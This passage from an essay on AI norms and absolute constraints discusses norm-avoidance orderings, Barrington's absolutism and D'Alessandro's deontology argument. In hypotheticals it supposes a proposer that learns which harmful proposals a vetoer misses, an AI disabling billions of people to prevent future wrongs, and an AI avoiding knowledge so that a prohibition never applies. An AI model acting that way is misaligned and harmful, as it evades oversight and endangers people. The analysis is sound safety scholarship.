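Lex fails in case 2 because the car didn't put the obstacle there. Lex therefore treats driving on the pavement as neither a violation nor the car's own doing, and chooses by reward. Lex-C prefers the detour because it reaches the same goal with less non-compliance. In case 4, Lex and Lex-C share the energy but don't buy any, because the agent itself created the exception. Lex-O permits the purchase because sharing was a goal in its own right. Alcaraz suggests Lex-C for anyone who thinks the agent shouldn't buy in this case.

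Lex-O gets all six cases right, but the test isn't independent of the theory. Alcaraz generated the cases by varying the same factors that the definition uses: who defeats the norm, whether a compliant route exists, and whether the exception serves a second goal. The result shows that Lex-O implements the intended definition in simple cases, but not that it would prevent norm avoidance in a real city.

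The orderings also differ in what the designer must specify. For all three, the designer must specify when a norm is defeated and when the agent complies with it. Lex doesn't need a list of goals, but Lex-C and Lex-O also require the designer to specify which steps reach which goals. If the agent can achieve a goal three times, the designer has to list it as three goals. Alcaraz hopes that existing methods for discovering sub-goals could supply some of this information.

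What an agent should do depends heavily on the list of goals. Cases 5 and 6 differ mainly in whether serving extra passengers counts as a goal or only earns reward. If an operator adds it to the list, a tram that should have left on time should wait instead. Each goal is also either met or not met, so a token gift of energy to the neighbours could excuse a purchase just as well as a generous gift could.

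Some exceptions are there for people to use. Suppose a rule forbids fishing without a licence, and is meant to make people get licences. An agent that buys a licence and then fishes has defeated the norm and done what it would otherwise forbid, so the definition still counts this as norm avoidance. Lex and Lex-C would stop the agent from fishing, and so would Lex-O unless the designer listed getting a licence as a goal. The structure of a norm doesn't show whether its author would welcome or resent someone using the exception, so the designer has to supply that information too.

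### The case for absolute constraints

A designer could try to prevent this kind of avoidance by writing norms without exceptions. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues that advanced AI systems should have some absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts no matter how much good those acts would do.

Part of the argument is that if an AI proposes to kill millions of innocent people, either we would really want this or the AI's goals have gone wrong. Suppose the chance that we would want it is one in a billion, and the chance of an error that leads to such a proposal is one in ten thousand. Once the AI makes the proposal, an error is 100,000 times more likely than our wanting it. A ban on such killing would therefore almost always prevent a mistake.

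Constraints could also help when the AI's calculation is correct. An AI that maximises wellbeing might replace humans with beings that turn the same resources into far more happiness. Its designers could train it to believe that humans are more valuable, but a false belief can have unexpected consequences. For example, the AI might conclude that human DNA is what matters and replace us with creatures that have our DNA but no feelings. The designers could instead give the AI a duty not to replace humans, which doesn't require the false belief.

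Barrington makes a similar case for corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. Many researchers have tried to make an AI indifferent to whether someone presses its off switch, which requires a delicate balance of rewards. An AI with absolute duties could prefer to keep running and still have a duty not to interfere with the switch.

All this depends on how the constraints are worded, as Barrington accepts. Absolute norms have no exceptions for an agent to trigger, but they can still have gaps. For example, an AI that must not kill people might make them so miserable that they kill themselves.

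Training raises a similar problem. Barrington suggests pairing a "maximizer", which learns to earn reward, with a "vetoer", which blocks proposals that carry too much risk of violating a duty. The maximizer learns not to propose what the vetoer will block, but the same training would also teach it which harmful proposals the vetoer fails to recognise.

### Could an AI with strict duties be dangerous?

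D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that even an AI that faithfully follows a respectable theory of duty could threaten humanity. Many such theories hold that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons to provide benefits. But having a child creates someone who will suffer as well as enjoy life. If having a child is permissible only when the benefits are far greater than the harms, and in a typical life they aren't, then having children is wrong.

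Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill give a related argument with a stronger conclusion, that we ought to do as little as possible. Everyday actions slightly change when people conceive children, and so change who will exist. Each action therefore helps cause all the harms in those people's lives, whereas doing nothing only allows harm.

An AI that accepted these arguments might refuse to help anyone have children. But it might also expect people to use it, or a later version of it, to create vast numbers of new beings. If it wanted to minimise its own future wrongs, it might prefer disabling about ten billion people now to helping create 10²³ later. If it refused to do wrong even to prevent greater wrongs, it might still try to persuade humanity to stop having children.

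Theories that avoid adding up harms have a different problem. Some of their defenders would toss a weighted coin to decide whether to save a few people or many. Given a choice between human extinction and the loss of half the population, this method would lead to extinction one time in three.

The best reply to D'Alessandro is that a designer can adopt a few prohibitions without a whole moral theory. A ban on killing that applies to each action would rule out killing people now to prevent later wrongs. The argument about doing nothing can also be disputed. D'Alessandro endorses Charlotte Unruh's reply that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when an action doesn't increase anyone's prior risk of harm.

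It matters whether a ban applies to each action or to the total number of violations, as the agents in earlier sections show. Suppose the delivery robot expects its operator to force it onto the pavement twice tomorrow, and it can prevent this by using the pavement once today. If it minimises its total violations, it will use the pavement today. A supervisor that checks each action would stop it, but such a supervisor can't plan ahead, as the trapped Pac-Man showed.

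D'Alessandro considers adding absolute safety rules to an AI's moral theory but doubts that the combination would be coherent. The theory might require the AI to discourage people from having children while a safety rule forbids it. Giving the safety rules strict priority can settle this conflict. The AI then picks the option its moral theory ranks highest among those the rules permit, even if this leaves a moral duty unfulfilled. The other objection, about risk, is harder to answer.

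### When every action carries some risk

Suppose the highest-priority norm for a self-driving car is to avoid collisions. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) point out that under strict priority the car will never leave the garage, because staying parked is the only way to avoid all risk of a collision. As with near-ties, even the smallest difference in risk determines the choice, whatever the lower-priority norms require.

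Banning every action with some chance of serious harm is no better, since that would rule out almost every action. A designer could instead permit any action whose risk is below a threshold, but D'Alessandro notes that this gives no guidance when every option's risk is above the threshold. An AI forced to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction must still be able to tell which is worse.

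Neufeld and colleagues relax the strict priority order. They train agents with a numerical penalty for violating each norm and search for penalties that produce good overall behaviour. Their score for a set of penalties gives more weight to higher-priority norms. A parameter controls how much more, and increasing it brings the score closer to strict priority.

In one test, the first norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, and a lower-priority norm forbade eating orange ghosts. Moving closer to strict priority improved compliance with the first norm only marginally and made compliance with the second much worse. With the chosen penalties, one type of agent broke the first norm in about 17 per cent of games and the second about 0.2 times per game. Without norms, the figures were 65 per cent and 1.9 times.

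A large enough benefit can still outweigh any penalty. Barrington wants to prevent that without making the car stay in the garage. Barrington proposes calculating the expected severity of each action's violations, rounding it to the nearest multiple of some unit, and using expected benefits only to break ties between actions with the same rounded severity.

Suppose we round expected deaths to multiples of 0.1. A drive to the shops with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone rounds to zero, so the car may go. A 1 per cent chance of killing one person also rounds to zero, but a 1 per cent chance of killing a billion people is ten million expected deaths. Actions with 0.301 and 0.302 expected deaths both round to 0.3, so benefits decide between them. Unlike Alcaraz's tolerance margin, the rounding bands don't move when options are added or removed.

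Small risks can still add up. If an agent takes twenty-five actions that each have a 4 per cent chance of killing someone, each risk rounds to zero, but together the actions are expected to cause one death. Barrington suggests rounding to a finer unit once an agent has taken some risk. The agent would have to keep a record of its past risks, and a company with a thousand robots would need one record for all of them.

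The garage problem also returns when the stakes are very high. If two actions differ by one in ten billion in their chance of killing all eight billion people, they differ by 0.8 expected deaths. They therefore fall into different bands, and the agent must choose the safer action no matter what else it gives up. That may be the right priority, but no agent can estimate such tiny chances reliably, so errors in its estimates would often determine its choice. A larger unit would avoid this but would permit larger risks to individuals. Barrington lets the unit depend on context but gives no rule for choosing it.

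Barrington illustrates another odd result of rounding with a case in which Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber. Exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will let many other people die. If the first chamber is empty, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives.

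If he knew the first chamber was loaded, he would have to refrain from pulling the trigger, because no number of lives saved could justify killing Amber. If he knew it was empty, he would have no reason to frighten her. But if he doesn't know, the 1 per cent risk rounds to zero, and he ought to pull the trigger for the sake of the others. Barrington accepts this result. Absolutists don't judge actions only by their outcomes, so failing to maximise expected value isn't irrational by their own standards.

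But suppose Ronnie can check the chamber first. If he checks, he won't pull the trigger whatever he finds, and the other people may die. If he doesn't check, he may pull it. So when enough lives are at stake, he does better by not checking. An AI that followed this rule could likewise have a reason to avoid learning whether its next action would kill someone, because the prohibition would apply only if it knew.
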